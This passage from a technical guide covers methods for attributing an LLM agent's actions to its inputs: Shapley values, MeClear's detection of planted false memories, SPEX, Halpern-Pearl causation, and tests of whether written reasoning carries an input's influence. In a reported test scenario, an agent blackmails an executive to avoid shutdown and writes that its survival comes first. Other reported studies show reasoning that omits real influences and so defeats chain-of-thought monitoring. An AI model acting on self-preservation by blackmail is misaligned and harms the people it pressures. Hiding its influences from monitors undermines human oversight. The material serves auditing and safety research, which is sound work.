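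An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. In the redundant version, the memory adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.40. In the joint version, it adds nothing if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 0.40. The ticket sentence also has a Shapley value of 0.40 in both versions.

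The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. With $v$ for the refund probability,

$$I(M,T) = v(M,T) - v(M) - v(T) + v(\emptyset)$$

| Score | Redundant version | Joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, each input | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value, each input | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Interaction | −0.60 | +0.80 |

One number per input is not enough to identify how the inputs combine. The Shapley values are 0.40 in both versions, and they would also be 0.40 for two independent inputs that each add 0.40. The leave-one-out effects differ here, but the redundant version's effects of 0.10 each could also come from two weak inputs that together raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.90. The developer needs to know the structure because deleting the memory leaves the refund rate at 80% in the redundant version but cuts it to 10% in the joint one.

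Measuring the interaction requires runs under all four conditions, and the sampling error from each adds to the uncertainty of the estimate. With 30 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error in the redundant version is about 25 percentage points for the interaction and 18 for a leave-one-out effect.

The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In the earlier example with the whole ticket and the praise memory, the refund probability was 0.70 with both, 0.20 with only the ticket, 0.04 with only the memory and 0.01 with neither. The interaction is +0.47 on the probability scale but −0.13 on the log-probability scale, because the memory multiplies the probability by 3.5 when the ticket is present and by 4 when it isn't. An auditor who reports an interaction should therefore state the scale.

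### What the Shapley value guarantees

For $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all components and $v(S)$ is the probability of the action when only the components in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

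- The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the total effect of all the components.
- Two components that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same score.
- A component that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If the auditor adds two outcome measures together, such as refunds and vouchers, the scores add up too.

These conditions determine how to divide the credit, but the score doesn't predict the effect of deleting an input. In the redundant version, the memory's value is 0.40, four times the drop that deleting it would cause.

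The Banzhaf value is another rule for dividing credit, and it gives every combination of the other components equal weight. If three copies of a memory are interchangeable, the Shapley value credits each with a third of their effect, while the Banzhaf value credits each with a quarter, so the remaining quarter is not credited to any copy. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) covers both values.

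The interaction formula extends to larger groups. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the interaction of a set $B$ is

$$I(B) = \sum_{Z \subseteq B} (-1)^{|B|-|Z|}\, v(Z)$$

A set's interaction is what remains of its effect after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. A component's Shapley value is its effect alone plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For the memory, this is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 in the redundant version and 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 in the joint one, so two opposite structures give it the same score.

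Shapley values can still identify the parts that matter better than leave-one-out scores do. *SkillShapley* (2026) computed exact Shapley values for the steps of an agent's skill file, a set of written instructions for one kind of task. On all three tasks tested, removing the steps with the highest Shapley values hurt performance faster than removing the steps with the highest leave-one-out scores.

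### What counts as absent, and as one input

Every Shapley value depends on what the agent sees when a component is "absent". Some methods delete the component, others put a placeholder in its position, and Causal Agent Replay resamples an absent step. Suppose that in the joint version the auditor replaces the membership sentence with "I have been a customer for ten years" instead of deleting it. The agent sometimes accepts this as a form of membership, so the refund probability with the memory and the replacement is 0.50. If the other probabilities stay the same, the memory's Shapley value rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the sentence's falls to 0.20, and the interaction halves to 0.40, even though the agent hasn't changed.

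Dividing a source into more components can also make it look more responsible. Suppose the customer's ticket states the membership in one sentence and gives the membership number in the next, and the agent needs both sentences and the memory. If the auditor treats the two sentences as one component, the ticket and the memory each get 0.40. If the auditor splits them, each of the three components gets 0.27, and the ticket's total rises to 0.53.

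*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with duplicates. If three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of 4.67. In a test with duplicated agents, the paper adds each agent's score to its clone's to compare roles. An auditor could likewise add up the scores of all the sentences from one source, but it is still wise to decide how to divide the input before seeing any scores.

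Averaging over incomplete contexts can detect influences that were inactive in the actual run. Liao and colleagues built 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next tool call from eight pieces of evidence, and scored all 256 subsets of evidence for each task. They labelled a piece invalid for a decision if it supported a competing choice and came from a source that wasn't allowed to determine the decision. Invalid evidence accounted for 2.7 percentage points more of the interaction strength than expected by chance when averaged over partial contexts, but 0.4 points less than chance near the full context.

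In one of these tasks, a user authorises two bags on a flight, but the context also contains an outdated preference for four. Qwen3-4B answered two with the full context, four without the authorisation, and two again without either the authorisation or the preference. The preference had no visible effect on the original answer, but it would have determined the answer if the authorisation had been missing. That matters to a developer worried about missing records, but an auditor should not cite the preference as a cause of the original answer.

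### MeClear: two memories that hide each other

The redundant case is a serious problem for memory audits, because agents often store the same mistake more than once. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove how badly leave-one-out can fail. Suppose that memories $m_i$ and $m_j$ are interchangeable, and that having either or both in the context lowers the agent's expected score on a task by $\Delta$:

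$$v(S) = u(S \setminus \{m_i, m_j\}) - \Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[S \text{ contains } m_i \text{ or } m_j]$$

where $u$ is the score the agent would get without them. Deleting one memory leaves the other to do the same damage, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. In a random ordering, each memory has a one-half chance of arriving before the other and causing the whole loss, so each has a Shapley value of $-\Delta/2$. With $r$ copies, each gets $-\Delta/r$. A fixed cut-off for harm would therefore miss a mistake with enough copies.

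MeClear works on the records that the retriever returned for one request, five in this case. It draws 16 random orderings, estimates each record's Shapley value, and treats any record with a value below −0.05 as a suspect. It then removes the worst suspect, the worst two, and so on, retesting the agent each time. It keeps the smallest removal that gives the best verified result. It leaves the memory store unchanged, because a record that misleads the agent on one request may be useful on another.

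Yang and colleagues tested this on 745 cases from ten long conversations, each with its own memory pool. They planted one or two false memories in each case and checked their effects. A case counted as redundant if either false memory alone caused a wrong answer, and as joint if each was harmless alone. MeClear ranked 85.9% of the planted memories at the top, compared with 38.3% for leave-one-out. "Recovered" in the table means the agent answered correctly in two trials after the removal.

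| Planted fault | Cases | Recovered with leave-one-out | Recovered with MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful memory | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two, either one enough | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two, both needed | 85 | about 92% | 91.8% |
| All | 745 | 56.8% | 82.3% |

The 92% follows from the other figures in its column and is not itself published. It makes sense because deleting either memory fixes the answer when the harm needs both. Nearly all of MeClear's 25.5-point lead comes from the redundant cases, which made up 38% of the test, so the lead would be much smaller in a store with few duplicated mistakes.

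In one case, the agent was asked which month John was in Italy. The right answer was December 2023, but two planted paraphrases gave January. The agent scored 1.00 without them and 0.50 with either or both. Removing only one therefore didn't change the score, so leave-one-out flagged nothing. MeClear scored the paraphrases −0.09 and −0.22 and removed both, after which the agent answered correctly. Truly interchangeable records should get equal scores, so the difference between these two comes from the small number of orderings or from slight differences in wording.

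ContextCite's linear fit recovered 81.5% of all cases, which is too close to MeClear's result to tell which method is better. This is expected because random removals also produce contexts in which one of the duplicates is missing. The test also required little computation because five records have only 32 subsets. Yang and colleagues could therefore have computed the Shapley values of their measured scores exactly, whereas their worst-case formula would require about 4,200 orderings to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every estimate is within 0.05 of the exact value. The method scores answers for correctness, so the auditor must know what the agent should have said.

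### Splitting blame between steps

Shah applies the Shapley value to the steps of a run. In this version of Causal Agent Replay, a step is "present" if the replay keeps the original action and "absent" if the replay resamples the action from the agent. The value of a set of steps is the share of bad outcomes when the replay keeps those steps and resamples the rest.

Shah tested the estimator on an artificial three-step run with a known answer. The outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and the third step had no effect. The exact total to divide among the steps was 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. When the replay keeps one bad step, also keeping the other raises the risk by 0.70, from 0.30 to 1. When the first is redrawn, keeping the other raises the risk by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. Each step's share is the average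 of these two increases, 0.455. Causal Agent Replay estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third. Adding the two effects of 0.70 would have given 1.40, which exceeds the total.

The estimator also runs each random ordering in reverse, which reduces noise. It reruns a combination of steps each time the combination comes up, because reusing an earlier result would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

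This recovery shows that the arithmetic works when the steps can vary independently, but in a real run they often can't. If the replay redraws the lookup but keeps the original refund, the agent may look up one order and refund another. Such a history is off-support in the sense described earlier, and a Shapley value averages over many like it.

### The cost of testing combinations

A context with $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, so five components have 32, twenty have about a million, and a hundred have more than $10^{30}$. Random orderings make it feasible to score single components, but scoring interactions remains difficult because a hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

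Testing every combination of inputs, where that is possible, shows that interactions are common enough to matter. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) scored all 32 combinations of five components in an agent's instructions and found 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases where a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. A developer who builds up instructions by always adding the component that helps most next can therefore miss the best combination.

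Screening the inputs first can reduce the number of subsets to test. Liao and colleagues padded some of their tasks to 12 or 16 pieces of evidence, then used a limited set of subsets to choose eight pieces for the full analysis. Screening that took pairs into account needed 135 subsets for 12 pieces and 193 for 16, and kept 92.0% and 87.8% of the invalid evidence. Screening by each piece's individual effect kept 81.6% and 78.6%. Even the pair-based screening dropped about one in eight invalid pieces when there were 16 pieces in total, and a typical agent's context has far more than 16.

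### SPEX: finding a few large interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) can find interactions among about a thousand inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Its opening example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where the positive meaning comes from "never" and "fails" together.

SPEX replaces some of the inputs with a mask token, measures the model's output, and writes that output as a Fourier sum:

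$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} F(k)$$

Here $m$ says which inputs have a mask, $k$ runs over all sets of inputs, and $F(k)$ is the coefficient of a set. A term is positive if an even number of the set's members have a mask and negative if an odd number do. For two inputs, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction, so it would be −0.15 in the redundant refund case and +0.20 in the joint one. If most coefficients are close to zero, SPEX can find the large ones without trying every set:

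1. It chooses masks in a pattern that lumps the coefficients into groups. Since few are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the pattern with certain masks switched on or off. The sign of a large coefficient then changes in a sequence that identifies its set. SPEX decodes the sequence with an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers a message from a noisy line.
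3. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other groups, which exposes more of them, and repeats the search.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the recovered coefficients predict the model's output under 10,000 new random masks. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average output.

| Material | Inputs | Model calls | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, best method with one score per input |
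|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, by sentence | 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, by sentence | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP reading questions, by word | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews, by word | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The number of calls SPEX needs grows slowly with the length of the input, but with 14 or fewer inputs, trying every subset would take fewer calls than SPEX does at this setting. On long inputs, SPEX still leaves roughly a third to a half of the variation unexplained.

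The interactions SPEX finds can be informative. For a HotpotQA question with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another test, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered a variant of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people, only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a harmless remark that pulling the lever might cause strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

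### ProxySPEX: fewer calls, one more assumption

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for most audits of a single action. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number to about a tenth by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three inputs matter as a group, some of the pairs and single inputs inside the group should matter too. They checked this on 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. When a set of inputs had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one input also had large coefficients.

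ProxySPEX masks random halves of the input and trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the masks. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one input, then on another within each branch. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which takes no further model calls, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tests.

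Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs, whereas SPEX needs about 20,000. Within this range, ProxySPEX predicted outputs 15–25% more accurately than LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses, and its lead grew with more calls. SPEX matched LASSO only toward the upper end of the range.

In the tests of MeClear, ProxySPEX was limited to 32 calls per case. It identified exactly the planted memories in 54.2% of cases, compared with 47.0% for MeClear, but the agent recovered in only 77.3% of cases. MeClear removed more harmless memories and left fewer harmful ones behind. That trade-off is reasonable for a defence, but wrong for an auditor who has to name the cause.

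ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, had lower errors than ProxySPEX in tests on 54 datasets. Like ProxySPEX, it fits trees, and it then uses the same samples to estimate and correct the trees' errors. The correction works well for scores of single inputs, but the bound on its variance grows with $n^{k-1}$ for interactions among $k$ inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

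None of this work on SPEX and its successors tested an agent's choice between tools. Random masks also remove about half of the input each time, so a high $R^2$ shows that the fit is good for half-empty contexts, but the fit may be much worse for the full context in which the agent acted. An auditor should confirm any interaction by deleting the inputs involved from the full context, separately and together.

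### When many interactions matter

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. Suppose an agent approves a supplier when most of its 41 reviews are favourable, and treats a masked review as unfavourable. If all 41 are favourable, scores for individual reviews explain about 64% of the variation in the agent's decision when reviews are masked at random. The rest is spread over a huge number of small interactions, including 10,660 equal three-way terms, so no short list of them would describe the decision. The accurate explanation is that the agent counted the favourable reviews and approved the supplier because they were a majority.

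Heavy duplication causes a different failure. Suppose the context contains ten copies of a hidden instruction, and any one of them is enough to produce the effect. If each input is masked at random with probability one half, at least one copy remains 1,023 times out of 1,024. The output hardly varies, so every copy gets a score near zero. Shapley values avoid this because they average over orderings in which inputs are added one at a time, starting from none. The first copy added gets credit for the whole effect, and each copy is first in a tenth of the orderings, so each scores a tenth of the effect.

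ProxySPEX has trouble when inputs matter only as a group. For example, an agent might call a translation tool only if the ticket and the policy document are in different languages. If the auditor randomly switches each text between English and French, neither text's language affects the call on average, but the two languages together determine it completely. Butler and colleagues simulated functions with this structure, made of ten random groups of five inputs, and found that boosted trees did poorly on them.

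### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long argued about cases in which removing a cause would have changed nothing. In overdetermination, several causes operate and each is enough for the outcome, as when lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. In an example from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her throw.

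Preemption can happen in agents too. Suppose the agent reads the note about praise and decides to give a refund. If it had been undecided, it would have opened a file of exceptions, which says to refund every late parcel. When the auditor deletes the note and replays the run, the agent opens the file and gives the refund anyway, so the note's leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley value does little better. It gives the note and the file half of the credit each, because either is enough for a refund, even though the agent never opened the file in the original run.

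Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) give an example from lending in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. A bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, splits the blame roughly evenly between her gender and her credit score, which the bank never checked. Changing either one alone would not have got her the loan.

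### The Halpern-Pearl account

The account that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed handles these cases by changing the suspected cause under chosen contingencies. In Halpern's 2015 version, $X$ is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. $X$ and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set $W$ of other facts such that, if those facts stay as they actually were and $X$ changes, the outcome doesn't happen.
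3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, with $x'$ for the changed value of $X$, $w$ for the actual values of $W$ and $\varphi$ for the outcome, it requires

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

For Suzy, $W$ is the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No such $W$ exists for Billy's throw, so it isn't a cause. For Alice, $W$ is the fact that she didn't fail a credit check. A man who hadn't failed one would have got the loan, so her gender was the cause. For the refund, $W$ is the fact that the agent didn't open the file. If the file stays unopened and the note is removed, the agent doesn't pay the refund, so the note is a cause and the file isn't.

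This also distinguishes the two versions at the start of the section, if we treat their probabilities as certainties. In the joint version, the memory and the ticket sentence are each a cause, because removing either one prevents the refund. In the redundant version, neither is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition, but the pair is. Each input is then "part of a cause". The earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions also allow contingencies that didn't happen, such as a ticket without the sentence, so they count each input as a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) likewise counts the lightning and the arsonist as causes individually.

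Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a number called the degree of responsibility, which Urbaniak and colleagues describe. It equals $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on the input in question. Each input has a degree of 1 in the joint version and one half in the redundant version. Unlike Shapley values, degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so two inputs can each be fully responsible.

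### What the auditor still has to choose

The account supplements credit-sharing with attention to the route that the run actually took. An auditor can often find that route in the log, which would show that the agent never opened the file. To hold this fact fixed in a replay, the auditor could stop the replay if the agent tries to open the file. This would be better than blocking access, because an error message might itself change the agent's behaviour.

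The verdict still depends on how the auditor describes the run. If Halpern's model had variables only for the two throws and not for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw and Billy's would get the same verdict. Likewise, the note and the file would get the same verdict in a model of the refund that had no variable for opening the file. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on a model as a feature of their account, not a defect.

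The choice of contingencies is also open to dispute. Halpern changed the definition twice after critics found examples with unwelcome results, and he writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines preemption and overdetermination without relying on a particular theory. It proposes a principle that theories of causation should respect and concludes that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate it.

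The definition assumes that the background conditions determine everything, so for an agent the auditor also has to fix the random draws. The search for a suitable $W$ can involve checking exponentially many sets, like the search for interactions.

Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with sampling. They draw sets of facts to hold fixed, test whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause in each, and average the results to estimate a score. They prove that, under stated conditions, the exact score is positive only for actual causes. In Alice's case, the method ranks gender above credit when the sampling includes facts to hold fixed, and credit above gender when it doesn't. But the analyst chooses the probability of drawing each set, and the average can obscure a single revealing set among many uninformative ones, or the sampling can miss it. Someone auditing the refund would do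 better to read the log first and list the few facts, such as the unopened file, that could have hidden a cause.

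## Whether the written reasoning carries the input's influence

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and an auditor trying to explain a run will naturally read it. Suppose the shop's agent wrote, "The parcel is late and the customer is unhappy, so a refund is the best way to close this ticket." This leaves out the note about praise, which accounts for 50 points of the refund rate, even though it sounds like an explanation. The note may have led the agent to write that sentence, or it may have influenced the refund without changing the reasoning.

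### Two paths from input to action

*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes such an agent as making two random draws at each step. With $H_t$ for the context, $r_t$ for the reasoning and $a_t$ for the action,

$$r_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t, r_t)$$

The model reads the context both when it samples its reasoning and when it samples the action. An input can therefore affect the action through the reasoning, by changing what the agent writes, or directly, or both.

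To separate the two paths, the auditor collects reasoning written with the note in the context and reasoning written without it. The auditor then combines each kind of reasoning with each version of the context and lets the agent choose only the action. In the refund case, the results might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Refunds per 100 draws | Reasoning written with the note | Reasoning written without the note |
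|---|---|---|
| Note in the context | 70 | 23 |
| Note removed | 68 | 20 |

Swapping the reasoning changes the refund rate by 47 or 48 points. Removing the note while keeping the reasoning changes it by only 2 or 3, so nearly all of the note's influence passes through the reasoning. However, two of the four combinations are artificial, and the agent may react to the mismatch if the reasoning quotes a note that has been removed.

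### Exchanging reasoning between histories

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran an exchange of this kind on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. A background job occasionally switches a file's lock and reports which file it switched, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work this out because it sees the full history.

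The models need their reasoning for this task. Without it, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock, compared with 1.4–2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4–4.8% with it. Replacing the reasoning with an equal length of dots did not help.

Mouseli and Moayedi exchanged reasoning between paired histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. In the first set of pairs, the file stayed locked or unlocked throughout. They had the model write reasoning for each history, then completed each history twice, once with its own reasoning and once with its partner's. They always took the model's most probable command, which removes sampling noise.

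| Pairs in which the agent moved the file | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| File unlocked, no reasoning | 18 | 31 |
| File locked, no reasoning | 4 | 9 |
| File unlocked, its own reasoning | 45 | 41 |
| File locked, its own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning written for the unlocked file | 43 | 41 |

Only some of these pairs are informative. In 45 of Qwen3-8B's pairs, the model's own reasoning led it to move the file when it was unlocked and leave it when it was locked. When the model received the "unlocked" reasoning with the "locked" history, its action followed the reasoning in 43 of the 45 pairs and the history in two. In the other 69 pairs, it left the file alone with either reasoning, so those pairs can't show whether it followed the reasoning or the history. For Qwen3.5-9B, the action followed the reasoning in at least 40 of 41 informative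 pairs. The history still shifted the probability of the move command, but rarely enough to change the choice.

In the second set, the background job switched the lock once before the decision, so the agent had to update what it first learned from the history.

| Pairs in which the agent moved the file | Without reasoning | With its own reasoning | With its partner's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
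| Qwen3-8B (122 pairs), file now locked | 17 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | 4 | 37 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (303 pairs), file now locked | 98 | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked | 13 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, both models mostly acted on the outdated lock. Qwen3-8B's reasoning corrected this, and its actions again followed whichever reasoning it received. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning stopped most of the forbidden moves but didn't increase the permitted ones. Its counts also reversed after the exchange, from 7 and 12 to 12 and 7, but the two kinds of reasoning led to such similar behaviour that the exchange could show little.

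The agent's action seems to follow the plan in its reasoning more than the facts stated there. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair, presumably because the rest of the text still supported the same command. An auditor who changes one fact in finished reasoning and sees the same action therefore learns little about whether the reasoning mattered.

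Reasoning from earlier steps is also an input, and it can go out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then an announced switch locked the file. When the model acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its old notes in the context and in 10 without them.

These experiments can't show how a larger model would behave. A model that can track the locks without writing anything down might notice that the supplied reasoning contradicts the history, and follow the history instead. Both models also come from the same developer. Each exchange covers one decision in an eight-turn task, so it can't trace an influence that passes through the reasoning of several steps. Such an influence may matter more in longer tasks. Keeping all earlier reasoning in the context lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7% over sixteen turns,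 but made almost no difference over eight.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, another model, when it navigated a small grid. They paired each of 396 prompts with part of the reasoning from a different decision and made the model choose a direction immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the reasoning and 13–17% to the move that matched the prompt. With four possible moves, the prompt's move was not much more likely than the two that matched neither.

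### Contradicting the reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tests an agent's reasoning by contradicting it. A second model rewrites one step so that it reverses the logic, denies a fact or premise, or swaps cause and effect. The agent continues from the altered step to a new answer $a^*$, and the faithfulness score compares this with the original answer $a$:

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

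Here $S$ is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1, as rated by a judge model. A score near zero means that the contradiction made no difference. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answers stay similar despite a strong edit. For an agent running on GPT-4o, the results were:

| Type of question | Mean faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
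| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one run, the altered reasoning began by denying that humans cause global warming, yet the final answer was almost the same as before. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning has no influence on the answer. But he also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view. If so, the later reasoning may well have produced the answer, and the score would be the same as if the reasoning had no influence. He edited only the first step, which left the agent the most steps in which to correct it. The size of the test is also unclear, since he gives it as 500 queries in one place and 30 traces in another.

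The same thing could happen in the refund case. If the auditor changes "ten days" to "two days" in the agent's reasoning, the agent may reread the policy document, which is still in the context. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes a comparison for tool-using agents. The researcher keeps the evidence fixed and measures how often that evidence supports the final answer when the agent writes its reasoning, when it answers without any, and when it continues from edited reasoning.

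### Text from an editor and text from the model

An editor's sentence may also have no effect because the model would hardly ever have written it at that point. The model may treat it as a slip and carry on as before. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such sentences with ones the model produced itself. It used a well-known test scenario in which an agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to shut the agent down and is having an affair. In some runs, the agent blackmails him.

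The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for instance, doubt or ethical concerns. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from another model or from a different run of the same model. All three kinds had effects close to zero. The researchers also had the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations that happened to express the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether.

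The difference may come partly from content, since a sentence of doubt that the model writes in the middle of a plan probably refers to that plan, while a handwritten one is more general. Even so, an auditor who wants to know what would have happened if the agent had hesitated should find a version in which it did hesitate.

Okcu and colleagues got strong effects by inserting a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given the action it originally took a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move, and even at 0.95 or above it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. But they made the model act immediately after the sentence, whereas Khanzadeh let the model keep reasoning, as did Macar and colleagues. An edit can look decisive in the first kind of test and irrelevant in the second, so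 a report should state which test the auditor ran.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

Macar and colleagues build on a measure from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). To score a sentence $S_i$, the researcher cuts the reasoning off just before it and lets the model continue many times, here 100. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means something different. The score compares the outcomes of those continuations with the outcomes when the original sentence is there:

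$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{outcome} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. With natural logarithms, a fall in the refund rate from 70% to 20% gives a divergence of 0.53.

This measure underrates sentences whose ideas reappear later. If the agent doesn't write "a refund is the best way to close this ticket" in its third sentence, it may write much the same in its fifth, and the third will then look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer reappears, and call the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations without the idea. In the blackmail runs, the sentences that planned the blackmail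 stood out under this stricter measure, whereas all kinds of sentence had similar scores under the simpler one.

### Reasons that the agent names but that hardly matter

In the blackmail runs, the agent sometimes wrote that its own survival came first. Removing these sentences barely changed the outcomes (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), although a reader of the log would probably take them as the motive. A divergence of that size would move a 70% refund rate by two to four percentage points. Sentences of this type were also the easiest to remove in all four models tested, taking about one to four attempts.

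This result applies only to the sentences. The emails that announced the shutdown stayed in the context throughout, and they could have influenced the agent through its planning or without appearing in the reasoning. To find out whether the threat of shutdown mattered, the auditor would have to change the emails.

An agent can also misstate its reasons in more ordinary cases. Even if the shop's agent writes that the policy allows the refund, the policy document can't have persuaded it, because removing the document slightly raises the refund rate.

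### Influences that the agent leaves out

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the text prompts the auditor to test the missing input. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measure how often omissions happen in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. (Chain of thought, or CoT, is another name for written reasoning.) They estimate $R$, the smallest share of answers that an input must have influenced, with the same formula as the lower bound on the probability of necessity. Their score is the share of answers whose reasoning names the input as an influence, divided by $R$ and capped at 1. For the note about praise, $R$ is 71%, so if the agent named the note as an influence in 10% of its refunds, the score would be 0.14.

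In one test by Bürger and colleagues, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning could not just have justified an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never named either as an influence, according to a judge model that did not count cases where the reasoning only restated the fact.

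These facts influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking reasoning written without the fact, putting the fact back into the prompt, and recording the answer at the point where the model had settled on one. This isolated the fact's direct effect, which was only about 7% of its total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

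A hint can influence a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and chose 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait", a sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices in the reasoning, so there may be no single false sentence for an auditor to find.

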